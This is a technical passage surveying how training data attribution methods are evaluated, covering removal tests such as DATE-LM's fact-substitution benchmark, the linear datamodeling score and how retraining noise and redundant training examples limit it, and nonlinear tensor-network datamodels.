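| EK-FAC, log-odds | 44 | 27% |
| Grad-Dot, original | 7 | 8% |
| Grad-Dot, log-odds | 22 | 17% |
| BM25 | 15 | 76% |
| All annotated proponents | 9 | 100% |

Changing the loss also helps on real text, but keeping only the top ten tokens made little difference under log-odds. Removing every annotated proponent lowered accuracy by only 9 points, so the annotations omit most of what the model's accuracy depended on.

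Park and colleagues suggest several explanations. A model could combine two facts, such as that the largest pyramid is in Giza and that Giza is in Egypt. It could also learn a pattern, so that a sentence calling a person from Bulgaria "Bulgarian" may help it call a person from Korea "Korean". Yu and colleagues found evidence of such patterns. Removing the examples that EK-FAC ranked highest under log-odds also lowered accuracy on other facts with the same kind of relation by 15 points, compared with 1 point for removing the proponents. After subtracting these side effects, the drop is about 29 points for EK-FAC, 28 for TRAK with log-odds, 13 for BM25 and 8 for the proponents. General patterns therefore explain only part of the difference.

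Annotations can also miss sentences that convey a fact indirectly. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) describes a model trained further on Persian text in which no sentence mentioned both the subject and the object of a fact. The model still recalled many of these facts in Persian. Knowledge from English could explain some of this, but removing the subject altogether reduced recall, even though the model had the same English knowledge. In *Rewriting History* (2025), Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues edited documents that seemed relevant to a fact and repeated part of a model's pretraining. They concluded that existing ways to identify relevant documents don't fully explain what a model learns.

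The difference between support and influence may shrink as models get better. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024) applied attribution to the pretraining of an 8-billion-parameter model. BM25 was again best at finding text that states a fact, but influential and supporting examples overlapped more in more capable models.

### DATE-LM's removal test

In *DATE-LM*, Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) designed a test in which word matching is less useful. They chose 20 substitutions, such as replacing Italy with Canada, and made each one in half of the training examples that had the original answer. This produced about 1,240 false examples, or roughly 60 per substitution, in a training set of 5,473. The queries were held-out questions to which the trained model consistently gave the substituted answer. For example, the model completed "Pietro Ferrero's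 life ended in" with "Canada" after training on examples such as one that placed the origin of caciocavallo cheese in Canada. The false examples are therefore redundant evidence for a substitution, whereas CATT's documents all teach the same fact.

Jiao and colleagues measured how many of the relevant examples each method ranked in its top 50. They then removed the top ten examples for each entity, retrained, and counted how often the model still gave the false answer. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B:

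| Method | Recall in the top 50 | False answers after removal |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.313 | 27.3% |
| Similarity of internal representations | 0.625 | 20.2% |
| Cosine similarity of gradients | 0.626 | 1.0% |
| LESS, another gradient method | 0.491 | 23.0% |
| Grad-Dot | 0.226 | 32.5% |

Representation similarity and gradient cosine similarity had almost the same recall, but removing the examples chosen by gradient similarity nearly eliminated the false answers. The contrast was similar for a smaller Llama model, which gave 28.3% false answers after removal of the examples chosen by representations and 10.2% after removal of those chosen by gradients. For a third model, Pythia-1B, the two rates were nearly equal.

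Jiao and colleagues also ran a version of the FTRACE-TREX test with ten supporting examples per fact. On Llama-3.1-8B, BM25 placed 87% of these examples in its top 50, while LESS placed only 4%. However, the model answered 39.3% of the facts correctly when retrained without BM25's top ten examples and only 29.3% when retrained without LESS's.

Neither removal test has reported results for a model retrained with nothing removed. The substitution test used only queries for which the original model had given the false answer in all five runs, so the rate of false answers started at 100%. Retraining alone would probably lower that rate, as it lowered accuracy to 86% in Yu and colleagues' control. Removing ten examples left most of the roughly 60 for each substitution in place, yet the rate fell below a third for every method. The comparison between methods is still informative, but without a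 control we can't tell how much of each fall came from removing the examples.

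## The linear datamodeling score: retraining on random subsets as ground truth

The linear datamodeling score (LDS) tests all of a method's scores together, whereas retraining without the ten top-ranked documents tests only those ten scores. To compute it, a tester trains models on many random subsets of the data and checks whether the method's scores predict how the output on a query varies from subset to subset. The LDS has become a standard measure in research on training data attribution, but randomness in training lowers it. In one common benchmark, a perfect method would score below 0.5 if the tester trained only one model per subset.

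### Datamodels

The idea comes from Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*. They wanted to predict a neural network's output on a given image from nothing but a list of the examples in its training set. For each query they fitted a linear model,

$$\hat f(S')=\theta_0+\sum_{i\in S'}\theta_i,$$

where *S*′ is the training subset and θᵢ is the amount that example *i* adds to the predicted output. The output was the margin, which is the network's raw score for the correct class minus its highest score for any other class. As in ContextCite's linear model, a penalty pushed most of the weights to zero.

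Fitting 50,000 weights takes many networks. For CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, Ilyas and colleagues trained 300,000 networks, each on a random half of the 50,000 training images. Their code trained a network in 17 seconds, so a machine with eight graphics processors could train about 40,000 a day. They used the same networks to fit a separate datamodel for each of the 10,000 test images. Datamodels fitted without the penalty to all 300,000 networks predicted worse than datamodels fitted with it to only 10,000.

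Two networks trained on the same subset can give different outputs, so no datamodel can predict each of them exactly. Ilyas and colleagues therefore compared the datamodels' predictions with the average output of 100 networks trained on the same new subset, and the correlation was above 0.99. This correlation pools all the test images, and it is higher partly because some images are easier than others. However, the relationship was strongly linear for the individual images they plotted.

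The datamodels also predicted the effects of removals that were very different from the random halves used to fit them. Ilyas and colleagues chose groups of 10 to 1,280 training images in several ways, removed each group from the full dataset and retrained. The predicted and actual effects, again pooled over queries, had a rank correlation of 0.98.

A datamodel estimates what a training procedure does on average across retraining runs, not what any one trained network computes.

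### From datamodels to a score

Park and colleagues measured how well the scores from any attribution method predict the outputs of retrained models, rather than fitting scores to those outputs. Checking predictions takes far fewer retrained models than fitting scores does. Datamodels then serve as an "oracle" that requires a great deal of compute, since their weights are fitted to do well on exactly this test.

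Park and colleagues considered several other ways to evaluate attribution. Looking at the top-ranked examples is subjective, and examples that look similar to a query don't necessarily influence it. A method may do well on a practical task, such as finding mislabelled data, for reasons specific to that task. True leave-one-out effects or Shapley values would be a more objective standard, but they require too much computation for large models.

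The LDS has five steps:

1. Draw *M* random subsets of the training set, all of the same size, usually half of the data.
2. Train *R* models on each subset with different random seeds, and average their outputs on the query.
3. For each subset, add up the attribution scores of the examples it contains. This sum is the predicted output.
4. Compute Spearman's rank correlation between the *M* predicted outputs and the *M* average outputs.
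5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for every query, using the same models, and average the correlations.

Suppose a training set has four examples, and a method gives them scores of 5 (A), 2 (B), 1 (C) and −1 (D) for some query. A tester draws four subsets of two examples and trains two models on each:

| Training subset | Sum of scores | Output, run 1 | Output, run 2 | Average output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
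| A, B | 7 | 2.1 | 2.5 | 2.3 |
| A, D | 4 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| B, C | 3 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| C, D | 0 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

The scores put the subset {A, D} above {B, C}, but the average outputs put it below. Two subsets are therefore one rank away from their predicted place, and the others are where they should be. With *d* for each difference in rank, the correlation is

$$1-\frac{6\sum d^2}{M(M^2-1)}=1-\frac{6\times 2}{4\times 15}=0.8.$$

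If the tester had trained only the second model on each subset, the two orders would have agreed and the LDS would have been 1. The attribution scores are the same in both cases, so the difference in LDS comes entirely from randomness in training.

The LDS depends only on the order of the sums, so multiplying every score by the same positive number doesn't change it. Adding a constant to every score also has no effect, because all the subsets are the same size. The LDS therefore doesn't test whether a method estimates the size of an effect correctly.

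The score requires *M* × *R* retrainings, regardless of how many queries or attribution methods the tester evaluates. The example above takes eight. Park and colleagues trained five models on each of 100 subsets, for 500 retrainings, and used 2,000 queries. At 17 seconds each, training 500 small image networks would take about two and a half hours on one graphics processor.

Retraining large language models on many random subsets takes too much compute. In *LoRIF*, Li, Le and colleagues (2026) tested a method for compressing stored gradients on models with up to 70 billion parameters, but calculated the LDS only for GPT-2 small, which has 124 million. For the larger models, they took one extra training step on the top-ranked examples and measured how much the probability of the query's text increased.

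### Expected leave-one-out effects

Measuring the leave-one-out effect of every CIFAR-10 training image takes 50,001 training runs, even with only one run for each altered dataset. Noise makes the real cost much higher. Write the output of a model trained on subset *S* as

$$f(S)=F(S)+\varepsilon,$$

where *F*(*S*) is the average over all random seeds and ε is the noise of one run. Let σ_F² be the variance of *F* across subsets, and σ_ε² the variance of the noise. Their ratio, λ = σ_ε²/σ_F², measures how much the outputs vary because of the seed compared with how much they vary because of the data. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, estimated a median λ of 3.43 over CIFAR-10 queries, for half-size subsets.

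As a rough calculation for a single image, suppose all 50,000 images have effects of the same size *e*, half of them positive and half negative, and the effects add up. Across random halves of the data, *F* then has a variance of 50,000*e*²/4 = 12,500*e*². Multiplying by 3.43 gives a noise variance of about 42,900*e*², or a standard deviation of 207*e*. Removing one image changes the output by only *e*, so estimating this change with a standard error of *e* would take about 86,000 runs with the image and as many without it.

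Random halves of the data are easier to tell apart because they differ in thousands of images at once. In this calculation, the standard deviation of *F* across random halves is 112*e*, about half that of the noise. Real effects are unequal, so the most influential images need fewer runs than this calculation suggests, but a typical image's effect is too small to distinguish from the noise.

Earlier researchers had found that influence functions predicted leave-one-out retraining poorly, and often blamed the method. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) argue instead that leave-one-out is "not broken, just noisy". They trained a small network to predict the strength of concrete, then retrained it leaving out one example at a time. They predicted the changes with unrolled differentiation, which follows the whole training run to calculate how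 the final parameters respond to an example's weight.

On individual runs, the correlation between predicted and actual outputs was close to zero. When Mlodozeniec and colleagues averaged both over hundreds of seeds, the correlation approached 0.9. The signal is therefore in the expected leave-one-out effect, the difference between the average output with an example and the average output without it. They tested one query on a small network, so the result doesn't show that measuring this effect in a large model is practical.

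Li and colleagues later ran a similar test on GPT-2 small, using 1,024 sequences of Wikipedia text as the training set. Before computing any attribution scores, they randomly chose 50 sequences to remove, one at a time. For each of 50 seeds, they trained one model on all the sequences and 50 models that each lacked one of the chosen sequences, for a total of 50 × 51 = 2,550 training runs.

To reduce the noise, runs that shared a seed started from the same parameters and used the sequences in the same order. To remove a sequence, the researchers deleted it from its batch without moving any others. They then averaged the change in loss over the 50 seeds and ranked the 50 removals for each of 487 queries.

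The average rank correlation with these measured effects was 0.397 for LoRIF and 0.365 for LoGRA, an earlier method that compresses gradients less efficiently. The 95% confidence intervals don't overlap, but they account only for the choice of queries, not for the choice of 50 removed sequences or the seeds. Any noise left after averaging would lower both correlations, so they probably understate how well the methods predict the expected effects. The training set was less than half a percent of the text that Li and colleagues used in their main experiments, so each sequence mattered more than usual.

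Reusing models trained on random halves of the data takes less compute. To estimate an example's effect, one subtracts the average result of the models trained without it from the average result of those trained with it. Ilyas and colleagues prove that, given enough models, this difference is proportional to the example's weight in a linear datamodel fitted by least squares. Like the Banzhaf value, it measures the example's average effect when about half of the others are present, not its effect in the full dataset.

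### Effects beyond the average

Removing a training example can change how much a model's output varies between training runs without changing the average output. Mlodozeniec and colleagues illustrate this with a network fitted to a few points on a curve. Removing one point shifted the average prediction at a test input the most, but removing a different point made the predictions vary much more from run to run while barely moving the average.

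They therefore define an example's influence as the difference between the distributions of outputs from training with and without it. The difference can be measured by the change in mean, the change in variance, or the Wasserstein distance, which is how far probability would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. In their terms, the usual LDS tests only predictions of the mean.

To see whether the choice matters, they ranked random training subsets by each measure for the concrete task and for handwritten digits. Of the 10% of subsets with the largest effect on the mean, 47% for concrete and 54% for digits were also in the top 10% by Wasserstein distance, but only 8% and 11% were in the top 10% by variance, about what chance would give. Of the methods they tried, only unrolled differentiation could predict changes in variance. A method with a high LDS may therefore not help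 find the examples that make a model's behaviour unpredictable.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues also justify influence functions better than the usual argument, which assumes a single best set of parameters. They prove that, under certain conditions on the loss and the learning rate, unrolled differentiation approaches the influence function formula as training continues, except for a component along directions in which the loss is flat. In the concrete task, the two methods' predictions reached a correlation of 0.9 late in training.

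### How retraining noise lowers the score

Averaging *R* runs per subset reduces the noise but doesn't eliminate it. To calculate its effect, Vary and colleagues use the ordinary (Pearson) correlation, which is easier to analyse than a rank correlation. Let *G*(*S*) be the sum of the attribution scores for subset *S*, and let *f̄*(*S*) be the average output of the *R* models. If the noise is independent of the scores, it adds nothing to the covariance, so

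$$\mathrm{Cov}(G,\bar f)=\mathrm{Cov}(G,F).$$

However, it does add to the variance of the outputs:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar f)=\sigma_F^2+\frac{\sigma_\varepsilon^2}{R}=\sigma_F^2\left(1+\frac{\lambda}{R}\right).$$

A correlation is the covariance divided by the two standard deviations. If ρ is the correlation between *G* and the noise-free output *F*, the tester will observe

$$\rho_R=\frac{\rho}{\sqrt{1+\lambda/R}}.$$

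Setting ρ to 1 gives the highest expected correlation that any method can achieve. Vary and colleagues estimated λ for three benchmarks. They used ResNet-9 for CIFAR-10, BERT for QNLI (judging whether a sentence answers a question), and GPT-2 small for WikiText-2 (predicting Wikipedia text).

| Benchmark | λ | Highest correlation, 1 run per subset | 5 runs | 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.43 | 0.475 | 0.770 | 0.924 |
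| WikiText-2 | 0.39 | 0.848 | 0.963 | 0.990 |
| QNLI | 0.19 | 0.917 | 0.982 | 0.995 |

The first two figures for CIFAR-10 are about 0.46 and 0.75 when converted to rank correlations. A method with an LDS of 0.75 at five runs per subset could therefore be nearly perfect. These limits are approximate because λ differs between queries and the table uses the median. The network trained from scratch is much noisier than the two that started from pretrained models, perhaps because its starting parameters are also random.

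Drawing more subsets doesn't help, because the formula holds for any number of them. With a fixed budget, training more models per subset means using fewer subsets, which makes the estimated correlation less precise. Vary and colleagues show that even with the best balance between the two, their bound on the error shrinks only with the cube root of the number of retrainings, so halving the bound takes eight times as many.

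### Correcting the estimate

In 1904, Charles Spearman showed how to correct a correlation for measurement error, and the same method can correct for training noise. The tester trains *R* models per subset, with *R* at least 2, and estimates the noise variance from the differences between models trained on the same subset. The tester then divides the noise variance by *R* and subtracts the result from the variance of the average outputs. This gives an estimate of the noise-free variance, which replaces the observed variance in the correlation.

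In the four-subset example, the average outputs have a variance of 0.636, and the estimated noise variance of a single run is 0.105. Averaging two runs per subset halves the noise variance to 0.0525, so the corrected variance is 0.636 − 0.0525 = 0.583. Using the corrected variance raises the Pearson correlation between the sums of scores and the average outputs from 0.934 to 0.975.

With this correction, the error shrinks with the square root of the number of retrainings, so halving the error takes four times as many retrainings instead of eight. On CIFAR-10, correcting with two runs per subset removed much of the bias that remained after averaging 20 uncorrected runs. Vary and colleagues also used two runs to estimate the usual five-run LDS, for comparison with older results. Across the three benchmarks and several attribution methods, this estimate took 2.1 to 5.2 times fewer retrainings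 for the same accuracy. Their implementation limits how much variance it can subtract, so two runs still leave some of the bias for queries where λ is above about 6.

Attribution scores also vary from one trained model to the next, so researchers often average them over several models, which usually raises the LDS. Vary and colleagues predict how much it will rise. If *c* is the ratio of noise to signal in the summed scores, and ρ_K is the correlation with scores averaged over *K* models, then the correlation with *E* models should be about

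$$\rho_E=\rho_K\sqrt{\frac{1+c/K}{1+c/E}}.$$

For example, if *c* is 2 and two models give a correlation of 0.40, ten models should give about 0.52. Predictions from two models were usually within 0.008 of the measured LDS, although a version of TRAK on CIFAR-10 needed five. Predicting the LDS this way reduces the work of computing attributions but not the amount of retraining. Unlike the other adjustments, it doesn't correct an error in the test. If a user can compute scores from only one model, the lower LDS is accurate for that user.

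Using a small number of subsets introduces another bias, because a rank correlation from a small sample tends to be too close to zero. The size of this bias depends on Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs of subsets that the scores put in the right order minus the share they put in the wrong order. For *M* subsets, an unbiased estimate is

$$\hat\rho_{\text{unbiased}}=\frac{(M+1)\hat\rho-3\hat\tau}{M-2}.$$

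If the true rank correlation is 0.40 and the data are Gaussian, the uncorrected estimate averages about 0.396 with 100 subsets and 0.365 with ten. The bias is therefore negligible in the standard protocol and matters mainly with fewer subsets. On CIFAR-10, 32 subsets with the correction were as accurate as 96 without it. Even four subsets gave a typical error of only 3.2% of the score, though 40 models were trained on each subset.

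The correction works only when averaged over many queries. In the four-subset example, the scores order five of the six pairs correctly, so τ is 4/6 and the corrected estimate is (5 × 0.8 − 2)/2 = 1. A method that ordered all six pairs correctly would also get 1.

Vary and colleagues correct for training noise on the Pearson scale, but the LDS is a rank correlation. To convert from one to the other, they assume that the summed scores and the outputs follow a joint normal distribution across subsets, which gives

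$$\rho_{\text{Spearman}}=\frac{6}{\pi}\arcsin\frac{\rho_{\text{Pearson}}}{2}.$$

The two correlations never differ by much, so the Gaussian assumption can introduce only a small error. Across 220 combinations of benchmark, method and number of models, the average departure from the Gaussian prediction was less than 0.006. The data were not exactly normal, however. On WikiText-2 the departure from normality grew as the researchers averaged more runs, which suggests that the noise-free outputs there are not normal. Neither subtracting the noise variance nor correcting for the small number of subsets depends on this assumption.

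### Comparing published scores

Li and colleagues compared several methods on GPT-2 small, using WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles that they divided into 232,585 training sequences. They trained five models from scratch on each of 100 random halves. These are the best results for each method:

| Method | LDS |
|---|---|
| EK-FAC | 0.394 |
| LoRIF | 0.343 |
| LoGRA | 0.312 |
| TrackStar, another method that compresses gradients | 0.262 |
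| Dot product of compressed gradients | 0.058 |
| Similarity of internal representations | 0.010 |

Comparisons within this table are fair because every method was tested on the same queries and the same 500 models. For each query, retraining noise multiplies every method's expected correlation by the same factor, so it doesn't favour any of them. Noise could change the ranking across queries only if the methods did well on different queries and those queries had different amounts of noise.

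Vary and colleagues report an LDS of 0.464 for EK-FAC, also with GPT-2 small, half-size subsets and five models per subset. But they used WikiText-2, which has only 4,656 training sequences, and started from a pretrained model. They also averaged the attribution scores over ten models.

EK-FAC's higher score on WikiText-2 does not show that it predicted retraining better there. With λ = 0.39, removing the noise would raise that score from 0.464 to about 0.48. Li and colleagues do not report λ for their WikiText-103 benchmark. If it were as high as on CIFAR-10, removing the noise would raise their score from 0.394 to about 0.51, and EK-FAC would have done better on WikiText-103.

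Even without the noise, the two scores wouldn't be fully comparable, because the datasets, the queries and the measured output all affect how closely a sum of attribution scores can follow retraining. The subset fraction also matters, even within a single dataset. When Ilyas and colleagues fitted datamodels to random tenths of CIFAR-10 instead of halves, different training images received the largest weights for the same query. In one case, the datamodel fitted to tenths found near-duplicates of the query that the one fitted to halves missed.

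## What the linear datamodeling score misses when training examples are redundant

Random halves of a training set seldom leave out every copy of a fact that appears many times. In the Controlled Attribution Benchmark, up to fifty documents teach the same function, and a random half of the data would include about 25 of those fifty. If one document were enough to teach the function's value, practically every model retrained on a random half would output it correctly. The linear datamodeling score (LDS) can't be used to identify a fact's sources if the retrained models' outputs don't change.

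### The best an additive score can do

Suppose the output follows the OR rule for *k* copies, and that each example enters the training subset independently with probability *a*. (The LDS usually fixes the size of the subsets instead, but in a large training set this makes almost no difference.) All the copies are absent with probability

$$q=(1-a)^k.$$

With random halves, *a* is 0.5 and *q* is 3% for five copies and 0.1% for ten. In a typical test with 100 subsets, about three would lack all five copies. With ten copies, there is a 91% chance that every subset contains at least one. In that case, the output is the same for every subset and the correlation is undefined. Hammoudeh and Lowd note more generally that as a group grows, the share of random subsets that contain all of it or none of it shrinks geometrically.

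More subsets would solve that problem, but additive scores would still have a ceiling. The best fixed score for a copy is the average difference it makes, which is (1 − *a*)^(*k*−1). This is the same for every copy, so the best additive prediction is proportional to *X*, the number of copies in the subset. Write *v* for the output. Since *v* is 0 only when *X* is 0, the product *Xv* always equals *X*, and

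$$\mathrm{Cov}(X,v)=ka-ka(1-q)=kaq.$$

The variances are *ka*(1 − *a*) for *X* and *q*(1 − *q*) for *v*. Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives the highest Pearson correlation that any additive score can reach:

$$\rho_{\max}=\sqrt{\frac{k\,a\,q}{(1-a)(1-q)}}.$$

| Copies | Subsets with no copy, *a* = 0.5 | Highest correlation, *a* = 0.5 | Highest correlation, *a* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
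| 1 | 50% | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 25% | 0.82 | 0.97 |
| 5 | 3% | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.10 | 0.77 |

Any method that gives the copies equal positive scores and everything else zero reaches this ceiling, because correlation ignores scale. The correlation is the same whether each of ten copies gets its Shapley value of 0.1 or its Banzhaf value of 0.002. A correlation of 0.40 could therefore come from a poor method, or from a perfect one tested on a fact with five copies. Averaging over more training runs reduces noise but doesn't raise the ceiling.

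The LDS uses ranks, so ties also affect it. The output here has only two values, so most subsets are tied. If tied subsets share their average rank, equal scores for the copies give a rank correlation of 0.82 for two copies, 0.31 for five and 0.06 for ten. But real networks almost never produce exactly equal outputs, and even a trivial difference changes the ranks. If irrelevant variation breaks all the ties at random, in both the outputs and the summed scores, the rank correlation becomes 3*q*(1 − *q*). That is 0.75 for a single example without copies, 0.56 for two copies, 0.09 for five and 0.003 for ten.

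Two of the corrections from Vary and colleagues don't apply here. Their correction for a small number of subsets assumes no ties, and their conversion between the two kinds of correlation assumes normally distributed data. For five copies, the conversion would turn 0.40 into 0.38, far above 0.09. The conversion was accurate on average in their own benchmarks, which suggests that few queries there depended on a single all-or-nothing fact.

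### The price of smaller subsets

Smaller subsets omit every copy more often. For half of the subsets to omit every copy, each subset should contain about 13% of the data if there are five copies, 7% if there are ten and 1.4% if there are fifty.

Ilyas and colleagues found the corresponding pattern in their datamodels. Those fitted to smaller subsets better predicted the effects of large subpopulations, while those fitted to larger subsets tended to do better on small subpopulations. If a prediction depends on only a few images, a datamodel fitted to small subsets may spread the credit over a large group instead of isolating those images.

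Small subsets make the test more sensitive to copies, but the retrained models differ more from the model being explained. A network trained on a tenth of CIFAR-10 sees 5,000 images instead of 50,000. It will make more mistakes, so the test measures how data affect a weaker model. It may also use different cues, like the digit networks that relied on colour when the training set was small and on shape when it was large.

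Small subsets also make it harder to detect examples that work only in combination. Under an AND rule, a pair has an effect only when both members are present, which is true of 25% of subsets at *a* = 0.5 and 1% at *a* = 0.1. The ceiling for the pair falls from 0.82 to 0.43. No single fraction is best for both kinds of dependence.

One response is to test several subset fractions. *SurrogateSHAP* (2026), which attributes the behaviour of text-to-image models to the contributors of their training data, includes LDS results for subsets of 25% and 75%. The paper describes its findings as consistent across fractions, but the LDS of some simple baselines changed considerably. On a collection of paintings, a baseline that used average aesthetic scores had an LDS of 0.15 with the smaller subsets and 0.03 with the larger ones. This change may not come from redundancy, but it shows that an LDS is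 hard to interpret without the subset fraction.

### Predicting a subset's output directly

The ceiling comes from adding up fixed scores, so a datamodel that allows for interactions can exceed it. Including a separate term for every combination of *d* items would take 2^*d* terms. Heidari, Arefin and colleagues (2026), in *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution*, avoid this by using a sum of a few products:

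$$\hat v(z)=\sum_{r=1}^{R}\prod_{j=1}^{d}(\alpha_{rj}+\beta_{rj}z_j),$$

where *z*ⱼ is 1 if item *j* is in the training subset and 0 if it isn't. This takes only 2*dR* fitted numbers. It suits redundant data because the OR rule for *k* copies is

$$v(z)=1-\prod_{j=1}^{k}(1-z_j).$$

Expanding this expression gives a term for every combination of the copies, but a sum of products needs only two terms, the constant 1 and the product that follows it. A second version of the method, the tensor train, multiplies a chain of small matrices, one for each item.

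In the main test, Heidari and colleagues trained small transformers to apply three relations in a row. For example, starting from 2, the relations +4, +7 and +3 lead to 6, 13 and 16. They used 24 groups of training examples. For each sequence of relations, three interchangeable groups taught one required relation and another three taught a second. Every model learned the third relation from background data. They trained a transformer from scratch on each of many random subsets of the groups, then fitted datamodels to predict the log probability of the correct answer.

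Groups that taught the same relation supplied identical examples, and the training set included those examples only once, so removing any one group from the full set changed nothing.

The first two columns below give the squared error on new subsets as a share of the variance in the outcomes. The last column is for datamodels fitted to 1,024 subsets. It gives the typical error, in nats (units of natural log probability), in predicting what happens when every group that teaches a relation is removed from the full set.

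| Datamodel | Fitted to 512 subsets | Fitted to 1,024 subsets | Removing all copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.687 | 0.669 | 2.74 |
| With pairwise terms | 0.467 | 0.348 | 2.13 |
| Kernel regression | 0.386 | 0.257 | 2.10 |
| Sum of products | 0.148 | 0.087 | 1.94 |
| Tensor train | 0.188 | 0.071 | 1.40 |

Doubling the data barely helped the linear datamodel, which is consistent with a limit on how much variance additive scores can explain. If the output were 1 when both relations were covered and 0 otherwise, the best additive scores would leave 60% of the variance unexplained, close to the 67% the linear datamodel left.

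This task favours the new method because a few products can represent its structure. The tensor train also works best when copies are next to each other in the chain, and Heidari and colleagues used their knowledge of which groups taught which relation for one of the two orderings they tried. The sum of products doesn't depend on the order.

The advantage was smaller and less consistent elsewhere. When the researchers fine-tuned the language model Qwen2-7B on documents associating sports with music, a linear datamodel explained 0.58 of the variance and a sum of products explained 0.67. On a news classification task, simpler nonlinear datamodels recovered attribution scores better when they combined results across different numbers of observed subsets. Better prediction also didn't guarantee better choices of data. With 1,024 subsets, the tensor train's top recommendation covered every required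 relation in eight of ten cases, while those from pairwise-and-triple regression and kernel regression did so in all ten.

The method also needs hundreds of retrainings for just 24 groups, so it isn't practical for scoring millions of documents separately. It also can't learn the effect of removing every copy of an example if none of the subsets leaves them all out. With three copies, one random half in eight lacks them all, which is often enough to learn from. With ten copies, a few hundred subsets would probably include none that lack every copy, so a tensor datamodel would have no more evidence of that effect than the LDS.

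### What adding up the scores loses

Heidari and colleagues also measured how much information is lost when a nonlinear datamodel is reduced to one score per item. They used each fitted datamodel in two ways on the same subsets. First they ranked the subsets by its direct predictions. Then they computed each item's Shapley value from the datamodel, added up the values in each subset and ranked the subsets by these sums, as the LDS does. These are the rank correlations with the retrained outputs in a version of the task with eight groups:

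| Datamodel | Direct prediction | Summed Shapley values |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.341 | 0.341 |
| With pairwise terms | 0.730 | 0.377 |
| Kernel regression | 0.738 | 0.386 |
| Sum of products | 0.571 | 0.282 |
| Tensor train | 0.697 | 0.358 |

Adding up the scores roughly halved every nonlinear datamodel's correlation. Perfect Shapley values wouldn't have done much better. In an all-or-nothing version of this task, they would reach a correlation of only 0.53 on the four-group test subsets. In a harder version with twelve groups, the tensor train's correlation was 0.164 for direct predictions and 0.031 for summed scores, and the other datamodels were below 0.05 on both.

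The loss is unavoidable because very different behaviour can produce the same scores. In an example from the paper, there are four training groups. Groups 1 and 2 are copies that teach one fact, groups 3 and 4 are copies that teach another, and the model needs both facts. By symmetry, each group has a Shapley value of ¼. Now suppose instead that 1 and 3 are the copies of one fact and 2 and 4 the copies of the other. The Shapley values are again all ¼, but different subsets succeed:

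| Training subset | Sum of scores | Output if 1 = 2 and 3 = 4 | Output if 1 = 3 and 2 = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | ½ | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 3 | ½ | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 4 | ½ | 1 | 1 |
| 2, 3 | ½ | 1 | 1 |
| 2, 4 | ½ | 1 | 0 |
| 3, 4 | ½ | 0 | 1 |

The scores are exactly right in both cases, but they can't be used to tell which groups are copies of each other. The scores add up to the same sum for every subset, so the LDS is undefined even though four subsets succeed and two fail. This extreme result depends on using subsets of one size in a tiny training set. If each group were included independently with probability ½, the sums would vary and their Pearson correlation with the output would be 0.76, but the scores still couldn't be used to distinguish the two arrangements.

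### Removing the top-ranked examples

A targeted test, like DATE-LM's, retrains without the top-ranked examples instead of relying on random sampling to omit all the copies. *The Journey, Not the Destination* (Georgiev, Vendrow and colleagues, 2023) used this test alongside the LDS for diffusion models, which generate an image by removing noise step by step.

For the LDS, the researchers trained five models on each of 100 random halves of two image datasets. For the targeted test, they took 50 generated images from each dataset, removed the 200, 500 or 1,000 training images that each method ranked as most influential, and retrained the model. They used the retrained model for part of the generation process and measured how much the distribution of resulting images changed. Unlike the LDS, this test doesn't require reducing the model's output to a single number.

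On CIFAR-10, ranking training images by pixel similarity did about as well on the LDS as the gradient method TRAK at some steps, especially early ones. In the targeted test, which looked at a later step, for every number of images removed, removing TRAK's choices had a larger effect than removing those chosen by pixel similarity.

Comparing more methods also requires more retraining in the targeted test, but not in the LDS. The LDS used 500 retrained models per dataset. The targeted test compared three methods at three sizes on 50 images, which takes 450 models if each combination of method, size and image needs its own. A fourth method would add another 150.

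A made-up case shows how the two tests can give different results on redundant data. Ten copies of a training example follow the OR rule, so one copy adds 1 to the output and the rest add nothing more. Another 20 unrelated examples each add 0.05. One attribution method scores each copy 0 and each unrelated example 0.05. Another gives the exact Shapley values, which are 0.1 for each copy and 0.05 for each unrelated example.

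| Test | Copies ignored | Exact Shapley values |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation over random halves | 0.96 | 0.58 |
| Drop in output after removing the top 5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Drop in output after removing the top 10 | 0.50 | 1 |

The method that misses the largest cause, the group of ten copies, still predicts the results of retraining on random halves of the training set almost perfectly, because nearly every half contains at least one copy. The Shapley values do worse because they predict that the output will vary with the number of copies, when it hardly ever does. Removing each method's top ten examples and retraining puts the Shapley values ahead, but removing only the top five doesn't, because five of the ten copies remain.

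Targeted removal therefore finds redundant causes only if it removes enough examples. DATE-LM's test removed ten of about 60 false examples, which may have been too few to reveal some of these causes. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes a variant that counts how many top-ranked examples must be removed before the prediction changes. This avoids choosing the number of examples in advance, but it takes more retraining.

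Wang and colleagues also explain what a method needs to do well on each test. The LDS adds up the scores of all the examples in a subset, so a single score that is far too large can spoil the result. A method therefore needs well-calibrated scores throughout the training set. For targeted removal, it only needs to rank first a set of examples with a large joint effect, even if the individual scores are badly scaled.

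### The case for the LDS

Low scores for copies are correct if the scores are meant to predict how the output varies across random halves of the data, because a random half almost always includes at least one of ten documents that teach the same fact. The LDS measures how useful the scores are for such predictions on average. It also doesn't depend on the tester's judgment about which documents count as sources or how many to remove.

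The linear datamodeling score (LDS) also rises with real improvements in attribution methods. Wang and colleagues developed a more accurate way to apply the inverse Hessian in influence functions. For a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, the LDS was 0.25 with EK-FAC and 0.6 with their method, with scores averaged over several models in both cases.

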